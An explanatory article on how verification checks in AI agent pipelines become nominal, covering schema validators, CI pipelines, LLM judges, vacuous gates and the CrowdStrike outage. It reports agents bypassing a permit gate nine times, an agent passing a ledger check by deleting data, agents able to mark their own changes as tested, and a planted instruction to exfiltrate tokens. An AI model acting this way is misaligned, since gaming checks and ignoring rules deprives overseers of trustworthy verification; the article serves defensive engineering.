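# Real verification and nominal checks in AI agent pipelines

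## What a check has to do to count as verification

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database search or a payment system, that decides which tool to use next and when the job is done. An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which agents plan, call tools, hand work to one another and change files, data or systems. Language models make mistakes, and an early mistake can lead to a deleted file or a payment to the wrong person, so developers put checks between the steps. A check is any step that inspects work and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. It may be a short program that looks for missing fields, a suite of software tests, a second model that reads the first one's output, or a person with an approve button.

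A check is nominal if its verdict depends little or not at all on whether the work is right. Such a check can run and report a pass every time, and on a dashboard it looks much like a working one. The overall damage from nominal checks is hard to estimate. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, cites a dataset in which verification failures made up 23.5% of all failures observed across seven multi-agent frameworks. That category also includes agents that stopped too early, so the share due to checks that ran and passed bad work is smaller by an unknown amount.

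### A refund agent and its checks

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds, a use that OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* proposes. A customer writes that their headphones arrived broken. The agent finds the order, reads the shop's refund policy and drafts a call to the payment tool with an order number, amount, currency and reason. The money is gone once the tool runs, so the shop could put three checks between the draft and the payment.

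A schema check would come first, because it takes almost no effort to write and run. A schema describes the form that data must take, and the check is a few lines of code confirming that the order number has the right number of digits, the amount is a positive number and the reason comes from a fixed list. It will catch malformed data, but it will also pass a refund on somebody else's order if the order number is well formed.

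The next check would be an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to read an agent's work and return a verdict. It would read the customer's message, the policy and the draft, and assess whether the policy allows the refund. It can catch errors that a list of fields can't capture, but because it is also a language model, it may misread the policy just as the agent did.

Human approval would come last, and probably only for big sums, since OpenAI's guide lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should trigger human oversight. *Guardrails and human review*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes how this works. The run pauses before the tool executes, the shop's software records an approval or a rejection, and the same run then resumes.

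Each of these checks is a gate, meaning a check placed before an action to stop it if the verdict is fail. (*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposed design for agents with built-in verification, uses "gate" only for ordinary program logic and calls a model that gives verdicts a "judge".) A gate's position matters as much as its contents. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain. If a reception agent hands the case to the refund agent, an input check that the shop attached to the refund agent never runs. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which here is the payment call.

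### Right by what standard

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether the result of a run is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and defines it formally. An oracle *D* takes a record *a* of what went into a system and what came out, and returns true or false. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that it accepts all correct behaviour.

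An unsound oracle can pass work that is wrong (a false pass), and an incomplete one can fail work that is right (a false block). Either property is trivial to get without the other, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that a check has never blocked a good refund even if the check approves every refund.

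Nobody can write down everything that ought to be true of a system after a run, so every test oracle covers only some of it. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, but takes ten hours. A test that compares the output with 4 passes the program. Similarly, a check on refund amounts will not detect that the agent has paid the right amount twice.

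Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which means that it returns no verdict for some inputs. A pipeline still has to handle those cases, and it fails open if it lets work through when the check crashes, times out, is skipped or returns nothing readable. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, attributes this practice to a wish to keep systems working and support costs low, and warns that at the least it gives administrators "a false sense of security". If the shop's pipeline failed open and the judge's server slowed down on a busy afternoon, a few hundred refunds would go out unjudged, whereas failing closed would make those customers wait.

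All of this assumes that someone has correctly stated what a right refund is. That statement is a specification. Verification checks whether work meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification itself is right. NASA's guidance for engineers phrases the two questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Suppose the shop's specification requires each refund to equal the item's listed price. A customer who bought $80 headphones on sale for $60 gets $80 back. A flawless verifier will pass every refund like this one because it meets the specification, even though it is $20 too much. NASA therefore bases verification tests on the approved requirements, but runs validation tests under realistic conditions, based on a description of how people will use the product.

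### What a pass is worth

Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 refunds and 100 of them are wrong. The shop can choose between a lax check and a strict one, both of which pass 99% of the correct refunds. The false-pass rate, the share of wrong work that passes, is 95% for the lax check and 10% for the strict one.

| | Lax check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Right refunds passed, of 900 | 891 | 891 |
| Wrong refunds passed, of 100 | 95 | 10 |
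| All refunds passed, of 1,000 | 986 | 901 |
| Share of passed refunds that are wrong | 9.6% | 1.1% |

A refund has a 10% chance of being wrong before any check and a 9.6% chance after passing the lax check. The shop has spent time and money on the check, but a pass barely lowers the chance of error.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *w* for the share of work that is wrong, *t* for the share of right work that passes and *f* for the false-pass rate. Then

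P(wrong, given a pass) = *wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)*t*)

A pass multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by *f*/*t*, which is 0.96 for the lax check and 0.10 for the strict check.

A shop does not normally see *f*. It sees the overall pass rate, which is higher for the lax check (98.6%) than for the strict one (90.1%). A manager can't solve this just by distrusting high pass rates, because the strict check would also pass 98.6% of refunds from a much better agent, one that gets only 0.45% of them wrong. The same pass rate can therefore come from a nearly useless check on a poor agent or a good check on an excellent one. If the agent broke down completely and got every refund wrong, the lax check would still pass 95% of them.

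Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation in full. If θ is the true share of right work, *q*₁ the share of right work that a judge passes and *q*₀ the share of wrong work that it fails, the expected pass rate is

(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

Their extreme case is a judge with *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₀ = 0, which gives a pass rate of 100% whatever θ is. Anyone who knows *q*₁ and *q*₀ can calculate θ from the pass rate, but the calculation divides by the bracket in front of θ. For the strict check the bracket is 0.89, so an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate becomes an error of about 1.1 points in the estimate. For the lax check the bracket is 0.04, and the same error becomes 25 points.

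The number to ask for is a check's pass rate on right work minus its pass rate on wrong work, which measures how well the check tells the two apart. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) borrow this measure, called Youden's *J*, from medical diagnostics. A *J* of 1 means the check separates right from wrong work perfectly, and a *J* of 0 means it does no better than guessing.

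Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute when wrong work is rare. The lax check gets 89.6% of its verdicts right, but a program that passed everything would get 90%. Collot and colleagues report a real case in which two judges assessed 1,000 labelled examples from a safety benchmark, 83 of them violations. Accuracy was higher for the judge that missed 36 violations than for the one that missed 20, because the first raised fewer false alarms on the harmless examples, which were the large majority. *J* was higher for the second judge, at 0.61 compared with 0.49.

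*J* treats a percentage point of false passes and a percentage point of false blocks as equally bad. Collot and colleagues chose it for comparing how often models misbehave, but equal weighting is a limitation for gates, where the two errors can do different amounts of harm. A shop that loses $500 on a false pass and a day's goodwill on a false block should track both rates.

A check also needs more than consistent verdicts to count as verification. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of LLM judges, found two judges in production use that gave nearly the same verdicts on repeat runs but showed severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It also found that raw agreement rates overstated judges' discriminating power by tens of percentage points.

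### Four questions to put to a check

Measuring *J* requires labelled examples of right and wrong work, which few pipelines have. A reviewer can answer four questions with much less, often just by reading the code and tracing one piece of bad work through it.

1. Can the check fail?
2. Does it look at the property that matters?
3. Does its evidence come from somewhere other than the work it judges?
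4. Does a fail stop anything?

Some checks cannot fail. In the sample code that OpenAI publishes for human approval, a loop prints "Approval required" for each pending action and approves it on the next line. This is harmless as a demonstration of the mechanism, but in a live shop the same code would approve every action without anyone reviewing it and still leave a record of approvals. Other checks can fail but are never triggered. For example, a rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's signature passes in a month with no such refunds because there is nothing to check. The direct way to find out whether a check works is to plant a known error, called a seeded fault, and see whether the check catches it. Here that might be a request to refund an order that the shop already refunded last week.

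Afoud and Wu define an act of verification by four conditions: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work, the verdict is binding, each verifier inspects one level of the specification, and the system gives up after a finite number of rejections. A component that accepts everything meets all four conditions, so the definition does not require a verifier to be able to reject bad work.

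The same paper acknowledges that any of its own gates will pass work that is "wrong in a way its predicate does not express". The shop needs to know whether it owes this customer this money. The schema check only tests whether the fields are well formed, which is easier to establish and only loosely correlated with being right. Every oracle is incomplete, so some gap like this will always exist, and finding one proves little. The important question is whether the mistakes the agent actually makes fall inside the gap. A schema check may give real protection against an agent that often drops a digit from an order number, but it gives none against an agent that confuses two customers.

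The evidence a check uses is a separate matter from who does the checking, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the judge sees only the agent's summary of the case, which gives the delivery date as last Tuesday. If the agent misread the date, the summary repeats the error, and even a separate, far more capable judge can't detect it. Five lines of code that fetch the date from the courier's records would catch it. Meiklejohn makes a related argument from Cursor, a coding tool whose agent writes the code for a screen, runs it, takes a screenshot and compares the picture with what the user wanted. The agent is checking its own work, which is normally the weakest arrangement, but it is inspecting an image rather than the text it wrote. Meiklejohn holds that the more the thing inspected differs in form from what the agent wrote, the more bugs a check will find. This is a practitioner's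 principle, not a measured result. It seems right within limits, since a screenshot can only expose errors that are visible on a screen.

Last, it matters what happens when a check fails. Afoud and Wu offer a little evidence that binding verdicts change how agents behave. They gave a small model questions that each required four linked look-ups. Without verification, the model answered none in ten attempts, and every run ended at a step cap or a token limit. When a controller enforced the checks' verdicts, the model answered eight of ten and declined the other two. The trial used only five distinct questions, and the versions with checks also had better loop controls, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checks alone. Afoud and Wu had set out to study confident wrong answers, but none occurred, so the pilot provides no evidence about false passes.

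Many gates are advisory, meaning they record a failure but let the action go ahead. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, from the manual for its policy tool Sentinel, lists advisory as the default: a policy is allowed to fail, and the failure produces a warning to the user or a log entry. The stricter settings are "soft mandatory", which someone can override, and "hard mandatory", which no one can bypass without removing the policy. Whoever deploys the policy sets the level outside the policy's text, so someone reading the refund rule can't tell whether breaking it has any effect.

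Timing can accidentally leave a check unable to stop an action. OpenAI says its toolkit runs guardrails alongside the main agent by default to save time, and raises an error if one detects a problem. By then the agent may already have begun to act. Developers can make the agent wait for the guardrails to finish, and they need to do so when the action is a payment.

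## Schema validators and build pipelines that accept unchecked work by default

Many of the tools that developers build checks from let work through unless someone tells them otherwise, so a check can be nominal without anyone having made an obvious mistake. The refund agent's schema check is a good example. Its author would probably write it in JSON Schema, a language for describing data in JSON, the text format that most web services and agent tools use. A hurried first version might contain one rule, that the amount can't be negative:

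```json
{ "properties": { "amount": { "minimum": 0 } } }
```

This schema rejects an amount of −500, but it accepts all of the following:

- `{}`, a refund with no fields at all
- `"refund everything"`, a bare piece of text
- `{"amount": "-500"}`, where the quotation marks turn the amount into text

The core specification, *JSON Schema* (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022), states that most keywords constrain only one type of value, and that a value of any other type conforms. `minimum` applies only to numbers, so it has no effect on "-500" in quotation marks, which is text. `properties` applies only to objects, which are sets of named fields, so it has no effect on a bare piece of text. The empty object passes because `properties` only describes fields that may appear. A separate keyword, `required`, lists the fields that must appear, and *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton,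 2022) specifies that omitting it has the same effect as giving it an empty list.

According to the core specification, "An instance can only fail an assertion that is present in the schema." This design lets a schema author allow a field to hold either nothing or a text of up to 255 characters. If the length limit also required the value to be text, "nothing" would fail. The design is convenient for describing data, but it is a poor default for a check that approves payments, where anything the author forgot to mention ought to fail.

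### Repairing the refund schema

Each change below stops a call that the earlier version would have passed.

| Change | What no longer passes |
|---|---|
| Add `"type": "object"` at the top | `"refund everything"` |
| Add `"required"` with all four fields | `{}` |
| Add `"type": "number"` to the amount | An amount of `"-500"` |
| Replace `minimum` with `"exclusiveMinimum": 0` and `"maximum": 500` | An amount of 0 or 5,000,000 |
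| Add a type and a pattern for the order number | An order number of `"n/a"` |
| Add fixed lists for currency and reason | A reason of `"because"` |
| Add `"additionalProperties": false` | An extra field, such as `"pay_to"` |

The result is this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
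    "currency": { "enum": ["USD"] },
    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong item"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Some of these repairs are easy to leave incomplete. `required` also applies only to objects, so without the top-level `type`, bare text still passes. The pattern needs `^` and `$` to mark the start and end of the text. Without them, it accepts any text containing eight digits in a row.

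A misspelled keyword can also disable a check. If the schema's author types `exclusiveMinimun`, the validator ignores the word and the amount has no lower limit. In every published version of the language, validators are supposed to ignore keywords they don't recognise, according to *The Last Breaking Change* (2023), a post from the project that maintains JSON Schema. Users like this because they can add notes, such as a database field number, without affecting validation. The project wants to forbid unknown keywords so that it can introduce new ones later without breaking old schemas. Forbidding them would also catch typos. But the change has not arrived, and *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft that Dusseault, Wright and Andrews are preparing for the internet standards body IETF, still requires validators to ignore unknown keywords. In the meantime, a developer can validate the schema itself against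 a stricter schema that allows only known keywords.

If the shop adds a delivery date and marks it `"format": "date"`, a validator with default settings will still accept the value "last Tuesday". JSON Schema's *2019-09 Release Notes* (2019) announced that `format` would no longer be a rule by default but an annotation, a note attached to the data for other software to use, because its inconsistent behaviour already frustrated many schema authors. Switching the checking on may not help, since Wright and colleagues still allow a validator to accept every value for any or all formats. They also define a strict mode, in which a validator must check the syntax of all the standard formats or refuse to process the schema. Even in this mode, a validator isn't expected to send an email to find out whether an address exists.

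The repaired schema is a real check on form, but it still passes a well-formed refund on somebody else's order, and no cleverer schema would fix this. Under Dusseault and colleagues' draft, a validation keyword may not accept or reject on the basis of anything except the schema and the input, which rules out looking the order up in a database. The draft also requires equal inputs to get equal results, so if the agent sends the same refund twice, a validator that follows the rules has to pass it twice. The shop needs separate code that looks up who placed the order and whether it has already paid. (A validator can also disagree with the program that later reads the data, as CrowdStrike's content validator did before the July 2024 outage.)

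### Build pipelines that turn green without testing anything

A build pipeline is a series of jobs, such as compiling and testing, that run automatically on a proposed code change. Coding agents' changes normally go through one before they merge into the main copy of the code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a team can make a job a required check, so that a change can't merge if the job fails.

According to *Status checks* in GitHub's manual, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not prevent merging, even if the job is required. Teams often want this, for instance when a job should run only if the payment code has changed. It becomes dangerous when one job depends on another. *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that if the earlier job fails, GitHub skips the later one, which then may not block merging. For example, a team might require only the test job, which waits for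 the build job. If an agent's change breaks the build, GitHub skips the tests and reports the required check as successful. GitHub's remedy is to make the dependent job run whether or not the earlier job succeeds.

The same page describes the opposite behaviour for whole workflows, GitHub's name for a set of jobs. If GitHub skips a workflow because of a filter or a commit message, the workflow's checks stay "Pending" and the change can't merge. A developer who has seen this happen could easily assume that a skipped job also blocks a merge.

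GitHub reports skipped jobs as successful, and CircleCI, which runs build pipelines for other companies, planned to do the same. CircleCI's *Paused*, a notice from spring 2025, describes the plan and its postponement after user feedback. The company later dropped the plan. In *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it chose to report nothing for a skipped job, so that required checks "must actually run and pass" before a merge.

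GitHub also lets anyone with write access to a repository set the state of any status check in it. Coding agents often have write access, so they could mark their own changes as tested. A team can prevent this by accepting the check only from a named app.

A step can also pass wrongly because of how programs report failure. When a program ends, it returns an exit code, which is 0 for success and any other number for failure, and the pipeline uses that code to decide whether the step passed. The command `run_tests | tee results.txt` runs the tests and sends their output to `tee`, which displays it and saves a copy. According to *Pipelines*, in GNU's manual for the Bash shell, the exit code of such a chain is that of its last command unless the `pipefail` option is on. Without that option, the step passes even when the tests fail, as long as `tee` saves the output successfully.

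GitHub's defaults make this more likely. MetRonnie (2025), in *GH Actions*, a change to the build settings of the workflow software Cylc, quotes GitHub's documentation. When a pipeline doesn't specify a shell, GitHub runs Bash without `pipefail` on Linux and macOS, but it adds `pipefail` when the pipeline specifies Bash explicitly. The line `shell: bash` can therefore determine whether failing tests fail the job, even though it looks redundant.

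Some settings explicitly override a failed check. In a GitHub Actions job, setting `continue-on-error: true` on a step lets the job pass even if that step fails. Teams use this setting for tests that fail at random, and it makes the step an advisory gate.

A test runner can also report success without running any tests. Before version 3.12, Python's built-in runner printed "OK" and returned 0 when it ran no tests; it now returns a separate exit code. The JavaScript runner Jest treats an empty run as a failure unless the `--passWithNoTests` option is set. With that option or an older version of Python's runner, an agent that moves the tests to a folder the runner doesn't search gets a pass. This is called a vacuous pass, a term from research on formal proofs for a check that succeeds because the condition it was meant to test never arose.

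Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers, offers a similar choice through its `failurePolicy` setting. It can send a change to an outside service for approval before accepting it, and `failurePolicy` determines what happens if that service crashes or times out. `Fail` rejects the change, and `Ignore` lets it through. The current default is `Fail`, though an earlier version of the interface used `Ignore`. A legitimate reason to choose `Ignore` is that a failed approval service could otherwise block the change that would repair it.

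### Judges whose silence counts as approval

An LLM judge replies in prose or loosely structured text, so a program has to turn the reply into a verdict. A natural design for the refund shop's program is to block the payment if the reply contains "REJECT" and pay otherwise. The payment then goes out even if the reply is empty or cut off halfway, or if the judge answers that it can't assess the case. It also goes out if the code catches a timeout and carries on.

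The strict check described earlier passes 10% of wrong refunds and 99% of right ones. If 5% of calls time out and count as passes, the check will pass 14.5% of wrong refunds (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10). If 10% of drafts are wrong, the overall pass rate rises only from 90.1% to 90.6%, a change too small to notice easily on a dashboard. The true effect is probably worse, because long and confusing cases seem more likely both to time out and to be wrong.

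The fix is to pay only when the program can parse the reply as an approval, and to send every other reply to a person or back for another try. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, follow this rule in software that runs agents in repeated attempts. Their tool for auditing finished runs distinguishes edited records from those that were cut short and those that never had tamper protection, and it signals failure whenever it can't complete a check. They argue that if a verifier exits with 0 on "could not tell", the build step passes even though evidence is missing.

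Their software also accepts a model judge only in combination with an ordinary program check, and both must pass. The judge can still block good work, but adding it can never raise the false-pass rate, however poor the judge is, because it can only reject work that the program check has passed. If the judge times out and the software wrongly counts that as a pass, the pipeline is no worse off than it would be without a judge.

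### Vacuous gates in agent software

Most of *Bounded Loops* concerns gates that are ordinary programs, and these have the empty-input problem too. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous if its condition also holds when the work is missing or empty. They prove that an agent can satisfy any such gate in one attempt by deleting the file it was supposed to fix.

One of their own gates had this defect. The agent had to repair a ledger that didn't balance, and the gate checked whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize, so the easiest way for the agent to pass was to delete every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't enforce this.

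A second gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, created its own empty list of citations to check. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for such citations. The gate built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a reference file of known law reports, then looked up every citation that matched. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", it passed because the file did not include that series of reports, so the gate found nothing to look up. Invented citations are more likely than real ones to name a series missing from the file, so the gate was more likely to skip the citations it was meant to catch.

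Code review is a poor defence because each line of such a gate is correct. It is right to require that debits equal credits, for example. The mistake is applying a rule about every item to a collection that may be empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested 57 agent tasks from their own catalogue of 69 and found 47 vacuous gates in code that had already passed review and shipped. They then found 14 tests with the same defect in their own test suite, including three security tests that still passed after they had disabled the function that registers tools. Their first scanner recognised only one of the two ways of writing the defect. They missed it even though they had just finished defining it. All of this software was their own, so the count is not a rate for agent software in general.

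The main fix is to require that the work exists before testing anything else about it. The ledger gate now holds a list of the original transactions and fails if any are missing, which also catches an agent that deletes only the difficult ones. Someone has to decide how much work to require, and setting the minimum too high will block good work.

After the repairs, the gates caught all 209 versions of the work that Bhardwaj and colleagues had deliberately damaged. This result overstated how well the gates worked, because they had used the same kinds of damage to find and fix the gates' faults. When they stopped changing the gates and damaged the work in new ways, 23.3% of the bad versions passed.

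Checking that work exists doesn't help if the work also supplies the answer, a separate defect that the paper calls self-attestation. One test covered a program that installs a software package. The program failed on many computers because their operating systems block that kind of installation, but the test passed every time because it used a stand-in for the operating system that always reported success. The stand-in needed to block the installations that a real system blocks.

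### A permit gate that agents skipped nine times

The ledger agent's instructions contained a rule that no check enforced. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes three weeks of trying to turn a similar rule into an enforced check on Zabriskie, an app for following live concerts that Meiklejohn builds with coding agents. Every proposed change had to come with a permit, a JSON file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to a second file with evidence such as test results. The build pipeline checked the permit, and the repository's instructions told agents not to treat it as "optional paperwork".

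Agents skipped, broke or got around the permit nine times. In an early case, the agent read the rule, acknowledged it and submitted its change without a permit. Meiklejohn made the instructions more emphatic, then added a script to block such submissions from the developer's machine. The script worked only if someone had installed it, and the agents had no reason to because it didn't help with their task. Later versions checked the files on the machine, which were not always the files the agent was submitting. One version rewrote the evidence file on each attempt and then stopped because a file had changed, so nobody could submit anything.

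The agents then began to comply, but the app still went down. A change that added a heart animation broke a rule of React, the framework that draws the app's pages, and almost every page went blank once it had loaded. The change had a valid permit, and the tests passed because they checked the page while it was still loading and showing the spinner. This happened during a live show. A normal rollback would have taken about ten minutes to go through the permit gate and the rest of the pipeline, so Meiklejohn bypassed them and rolled back directly on the hosting service.

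The repair was a test that opens the page and fails on any uncaught error. It could have existed from the start, but Meiklejohn admits to focusing on whether agents filed permits and forgetting to ask whether the permits proved anything. This is one developer's account of one app, with no comparison case. Still, the two gates failed for different reasons and need separate repairs. Agents could avoid the early gate because part of it was optional. The later gate was hard to avoid, but it checked only whether permits had been filed.

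### Written rules compared with an enforced gate

Meiklejohn concludes that text in a rules file does not constrain an agent. Dhuri (2026) tested this in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* with a 278-word rules file. Three coding agents faced four temptations: a forbidden route to a service, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and a recommendation to install an invented package. Each agent worked with no file, with the rules file plus one rule about the temptation, or with a neutral file of similar length. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter without a model that checked each request against a fixed list of forbidden ones.

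With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. In the runs with the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the rules file because of a mistake in its script. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but the script ran them only with it. Misbehaviour was to be measured from the service's own request log, which blocked requests never reached. The measure was therefore zero in both conditions whatever the agents did, which made it a vacuous pass. Dhuri found the error in November, disclosed it, and counted attempts from the gate's records instead. There were three without the file and two with it, too few to show a difference.

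There is some sign that the file influenced behaviour, so written rules may well make bad actions rarer. In all five runs without the file, one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it had found. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt.

They also depend on how each agent interprets them. In a separate set of ordinary coding tasks, the file included an instruction to require a special key for any operation a caller might repeat, so that a repeat has no further effect. It also included an instruction to do exactly what the task asked. Three of the four agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the key where the task hadn't mentioned it, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri concedes that Codex CLI's interpretation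 was defensible.

Dhuri's filter produced the same result for every agent only because someone had listed each forbidden request in advance. In the refund shop, a list like that could stop the agent from calling an administrator's tool, but not from making a permitted payment on the wrong order.

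## CrowdStrike's content validator and the July 2024 outage

A check can catch many errors and still pass a disastrous one if it relies on a wrong description of the program that will use the work. The validator at CrowdStrike, which sells security software to airlines, hospitals and banks, had this flaw. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small configuration file that the validator had passed, and the file crashed Windows on the machines that loaded it.

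Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them ran critical services, so the outage grounded flights, forced hospitals to cancel surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems. At a congressional hearing that September, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

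No AI agent was involved. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, asked whether AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, answered that AI was not responsible and that the release followed the company's standard process. The case still matters for agent pipelines because in them, too, one program often checks data and another acts on it.

### From a blank form to a crash

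CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a customer's computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see almost everything that happens and is hard for an attacker to switch off. But an error there can crash the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't restart after a failure the way an ordinary application can.

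CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code fairly rarely. To keep up with new threats, it sends the sensor fresh detection rules, which Meyers said happens 10 to 12 times a day. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes four parts of this system:

- A **template type** is like a blank form. It lists the fields that a detection rule can use, and CrowdStrike builds it into the sensor's code.
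- A **template instance** is a completed form. It gives a pattern for the data in each field to match. A wildcard pattern matches anything.
- The **content validator** checks template instances before release. It compares them with a definitions file that states, among other things, how many fields each template type has.
- The **content interpreter** is part of the sensor on the customer's machine. It compares the patterns with data that the sensor has collected.

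Version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor, released in February 2024, added a template type for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definitions file gave this template type 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values.

One of the instances that CrowdStrike released on 19 July had a real pattern in the 21st field. The validator checked it against the 21-field definition and passed it. When Windows next notified a sensor of named pipe activity, the interpreter tried to fetch the 21st memory address from a list of 20. It read whatever number came after the end of the list.

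The interpreter's one remaining safeguard checked that the address wasn't zero, which would indicate a missing value. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the stray number wasn't zero, so the check passed and the interpreter tried to read from that address. There was no valid memory there, and Windows crashed. The address had never been on the list, but the safeguard didn't test for that.

CrowdStrike attributes the false pass to a logic error in the validator. But by the company's own account, the definition the validator used was wrong about the sensor. The validator seems to have applied that definition correctly, and the instance was valid under it.

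### Why earlier tests and releases didn't reveal the mismatch

The mismatch was on customers' machines for almost five months before it caused any trouble. CrowdStrike had tested the new template type with 12 fixed automated test cases, all of which used a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test on 5 March used an instance designed to match any possible value. The four instances CrowdStrike released to customers between 5 March and 24 April also had a wildcard in that field, and they worked as expected. A wildcard accepts anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. The sensor also went through Microsoft's certification programme, but those tests used the channel files (the files that carry the instances) available at the time.

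All of these passes were vacuous for the 21st field. When that field holds a wildcard, a sensor with the mismatch behaves the same as one without it. The ratio *f*/*t* from Bayes' theorem is therefore 1, and a pass provides no evidence either way. An engineer who put the chance of a mismatch at 5% in February should still have put it at 5% after all the tests and the four releases. One test with a real pattern in that field would very probably have crashed the test machine and revealed the mismatch.

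CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons the company released the July instances: the testing in March, trust in the validator's checks, and the earlier successful releases. All three had the same gap, so together they were weaker evidence than they seem. The tests and earlier releases never used the 21st field, and the validator took the number of fields from a file that nobody had compared with the sensor's code.

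Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told Congress that CrowdStrike had used its validation and testing processes for a decade, and that they missed a mismatch "which had not occurred before". More accurately, no content had exposed the mismatch before. At 10 updates a day, CrowdStrike would have released about 1,400 content updates between the February sensor release and the outage, but its review lists only four earlier instances of the new template type, none of which used the last field. The validator may well have stopped many other errors over the decade, but its check on whether the sensor could supply the data that a rule needed was nominal.

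### Six findings and their remedies

The root cause analysis lists six findings. Some of the remedies improve the validator or the checks around it, and others limit the damage when bad content passes.

| Finding | Remedy | Repairs the validator or limits the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the sensor's code | Its build tool now compares them when it compiles the sensor | Supports the validator, by making its definition match the sensor |
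| The interpreter did not check whether it was reading past the end of its list | A bounds check now prevents this, and the corrected sensor supplies 21 values | The bounds check limits the damage; the corrected count removes the mismatch |
| Tests of the template type had a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests now try a real pattern in every field | Neither directly; the tests can expose a mismatch before the sensor ships |
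| The validator assumed that the interpreter would receive 21 values | It now allows only a wildcard in the 21st field; CrowdStrike also planned a general check for rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Repairs the validator |
| Testing one instance with a new template type did not show how later instances would behave in the interpreter | CrowdStrike now tests every new instance | Backs up the validator with a separate test |
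| New instances did not go out in stages | CrowdStrike now releases them in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them | Limits the damage |

The wildcard rule would have stopped the July file, but it doesn't protect other template types. The general check covers them all if someone keeps an accurate record of what each version of the sensor supplies. Keeping that record was harder in August 2024, while CrowdStrike was correcting the sensor, because corrected sensors supplied 21 values and uncorrected ones supplied 20.

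Testing each instance in the interpreter seems the most valuable of the repairs, because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the interpreter. It could also expose mismatches unrelated to the number of fields, such as a pattern that the interpreter and validator parse differently. However, it takes time on every release and covers only the sensor versions on the test machines.

### Staged release as a second line of defence

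In a staged release, an update goes to a small group of machines first and reaches more only if those machines stay healthy. This can limit the damage when a check wrongly passes an update, whatever the cause of the error. CrowdStrike already released the sensor's code this way, starting with its own computers and then moving to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These protections did not cover detection content. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this content went to all customers in one session. He said the company had not treated it as code because it was configuration information, but the interpreter acted on it inside the kernel.

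CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but those that had already crashed had to be repaired by hand at first. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of Windows sensors back online. A staged rollout would probably have revealed the fault quickly in its first stage, because the crash came with the next named pipe notification. If that stage had included 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, which would still have been a serious incident.

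A rollout stage can also pass because none of its machines could have failed. The fault affected only Windows machines running sensor version 7.11 or later, so a first stage made up of Macs or older sensors would have shown no problems. A stage can catch harm only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. A crash is obvious, but a shop may not learn for weeks that it refunded the wrong customer. But waiting also has a drawback, and Meyers warned that customers who delay updates go without the latest information about threats.

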